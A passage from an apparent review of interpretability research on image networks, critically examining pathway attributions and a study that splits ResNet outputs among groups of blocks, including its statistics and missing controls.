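| Averaged estimate, applied to units | 0.010 | 0.099 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.096 |

Calculating contributions for units rather than pixels clearly helped. One likely reason is that removing a single pixel from an object hardly matters, whereas a unit responds to a whole group of related pixels. The maps also changed when Khakzar and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random ones, as they should if they describe what the network learned.

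But Grad-CAM, which weights the maps in the last convolutional layer without selecting a path, did about as well. The results are therefore good evidence that the highlighted regions matter, but weaker evidence that the selected path is the reason. Also, the retraining test shows which pixels are useful to a newly trained network, and the original network may have relied on others.

In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) traced how single pixels spread through VGG-16. They could match strong pathways to parts of an object, but for pictures with several separate digits, they concluded that the network processed the image as a whole rather than digit by digit. Their method adds 1 to every filter weight, so the strength of a pathway doesn't measure the pixel's actual contribution.

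### Dividing a residual network into groups of blocks

Each block in a residual network (ResNet) adds its output to a shortcut, as transformer blocks do. An image's information can go through a block or around it, so *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) treats the network as a large collection of paths. That view doesn't show how much each path contributes to a particular answer.

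Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, addressed this by running each image through every version of a network that they could make by switching blocks off. The shortcuts always stayed in place. They then divided the full network's output among all possible groups of blocks. With two blocks, the calculation might look like this:

| Blocks switched on | Output | Effect assigned to this group |
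|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 (the starting value) |
| First only | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Second only | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Both | 7 | 7 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 3 |

The individual effects are 2 and 1. Together with the starting value they make 4, so the remaining 3 is a joint effect that appears only when both blocks run. The general formula for a group S is:

Δ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

The sum runs over every group T contained in S, including the empty group and S itself. Here v(T) is the output with only the blocks in T switched on, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of blocks in S and T. The effects of all the groups add up to exactly the full network's output, whereas adding up the outputs would give 13 in the example, because shared effects would be counted several times.

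ResNet-18 has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty groups of blocks. ResNet-34 has sixteen blocks and 65,535 such groups. Yan and colleagues call the groups with the largest effects "implicit residual experts".

### Which group sizes have the largest effects

Yan and colleagues squared the effects and added them up for each group size. The totals peaked at groups of five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. In ResNet-18, groups of four to six blocks accounted for 71.6% of the total for the predicted class's score, while groups of up to three accounted for 14.2%. They conclude that the network depends mostly on joint effects of many blocks.

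However, much of this pattern could come from the arithmetic. The effect of a single block combines two outputs, while the effect of a group of five adds and subtracts 2⁵ = 32 outputs. If ResNet-18's 256 outputs were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, groups of five and groups of six would each have an expected share of 27.3% of the total. The actual shares were 27.2% and 23.1%. For ResNet-34, random numbers would give a peak at eleven, close to the actual peak at ten.

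Yan and colleagues checked whether the peak arises only because there are more mid-sized groups. They found that the average squared effect still grew with group size, and was 32 times as large for all eight blocks as for single blocks. Random numbers would make it 128 times as large, so this check doesn't rule out arithmetic as the explanation for the peak. The real outputs are not random, but the location of the peak is little evidence of how blocks work together. Repeating the calculation after shuffling the outputs among the block combinations would be a useful control.

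The large effects also don't work like a small set of chosen experts. Across the scores for all classes, Yan and colleagues found that the largest quarter of ResNet-18's effects accounted for 93.6% of the squared total, but adding up only those effects gave the network's original answer for 30.5% of images. Adding up the largest half gave it for 87.7%. In ResNet-34, the largest half accounted for 97.9% of the squared total but gave the original answer for 0.6% of images.

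Many effects have opposite signs and cancel out, so omitting some of them leaves others uncancelled. When only the joint effect of all eight blocks was omitted, ResNet-18 kept its original answer for just 20.1% of images. In a mixture-of-experts layer, by contrast, omitting the experts that the router didn't choose doesn't change the output.

### A shared core and a small difference between classes

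To test whether different images depend on different groups, Yan and colleagues used ten photographs from each of 1,000 classes. For each image, they listed the 32 groups with the largest effects, then compared pairs of lists. The overlap score is the number of groups on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

In ResNet-18, the average overlap between an image's list and a single list for the whole collection was 0.87, or about 30 of the 32 groups, so nearly all images shared a large core of groups. The lists for two images of the same class had an overlap of 0.833, compared with 0.815 for images of different classes, and both figures correspond to about 29 shared groups.

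The class difference is tiny but probably real. It fell from 0.018 to 0.0003 when Yan and colleagues shuffled the class labels. Randomly chosen lists of the same length overlapped by only 0.068, so list length doesn't explain the shared core. ResNet-34 showed the same pattern.

Yan and colleagues didn't test an untrained network or match the pairs for appearance, so these controls don't show that training produced the difference or that the difference reflects objects.

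The difference was much larger when they measured effects only on the score of each image's predicted class, with an overlap of 0.42 within classes and 0.32 between them. For 24.2% of images, the most similar list belonged to an image of the same class, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. When they used the scores of all classes, this was true of only 0.39% of images.

But this version compares effects on different outputs, such as the hummingbird score for a hummingbird image and the shark score for a shark image. The lists could differ because the scores differ, even if the network processed both images in the same way. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence depends on the network's decision and consider the comparison using all scores more conservative. Measuring effects on the same class's score for every image would remove the problem.

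The large core seems to conflict with *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), which reports that the important paths of different classes barely overlapped. That result is for single neurons in the higher layers, whereas a block contains many neurons and can serve many classes.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a similar contrast in language models. Circuits made of whole components varied little between examples, but removing one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to a task but varied more between examples. How distinct the paths appear may therefore depend a good deal on the size of the parts researchers compare. An expert is also a large part, so two images could use the same expert but depend on different neurons inside it.

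### Whether this is routing

Yan and colleagues say that ResNets perform "an implicit form of soft routing", although their more detailed discussion calls this a limited interpretation. Every block runs on every image, and the network never computes a choice between blocks. The hummingbird network also keeps all its parts active, but it has gates that an experimenter could override. A ResNet has no gates, and researchers had to run it hundreds or thousands of times to list the important groups.

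Variation in what contributes to an answer is also too common to count as routing. Suppose a simple model adds up the amounts of red and blue in a picture. Red would contribute most for a tomato and blue for the sea, but nobody would say the model routes its inputs. "Input-dependent contribution" would be a more accurate name for what Yan and colleagues measured.

Their result is still relevant to routed networks, where attention steps, ordinary blocks and experts can all contribute differently to different images even when the log doesn't change.

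### Networks with blocks removed

The decomposition describes the intact network only if the versions with missing blocks are informative about it. The effects always add up to the full output, but the formula ensures this for any 256 numbers.

In the two-block example, adding the second block to an empty network raises the output by 1, from 1 to 2. Removing it from the full network lowers the output by 4, from 7 to 3. Both figures are correct, but the second describes a change to the network that people use. Yan and colleagues calculate a block's individual effect in ResNet-18 by comparing the empty network, which has no active blocks, with a network in which only that block is active. Neither was trained to classify images.

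In another experiment, they multiplied the output of every block in ResNet-18 by the same factor, without retraining. With a factor of 0.95, the network gave its original answer for 93.8% of images. This fell to 73.1% with a factor of 0.8 and to 5.2% with 0.5. Switching blocks off completely is a different change, but some of the joint effects may also reflect how the network breaks down when blocks are missing rather than how the blocks normally work together.

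*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) describes a gentler intervention for vision transformers, meant to find the connections that depend on the object in a photograph. The method removes the object, fills the gap to match the background, and runs both pictures through the network. It then replaces the original picture's internal values with those from the edited picture, one connection at a time. Connections that respond only to the background carry nearly the same values for both pictures, so swapping the values has little effect. The resulting circuits had up to ten times fewer connections than those from earlier methods while preserving performance.

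One could also erase a piece of background of the same size to control for traces of editing. With that control, the method could test for information missing from a router's record. For a photograph of a bird, one could keep all of V-MoE's routing choices and gate weights fixed and replace one expert's output with its output for the same picture with the bird erased. If the classification changed, that expert would have contributed information about the bird that the routing record doesn't contain.
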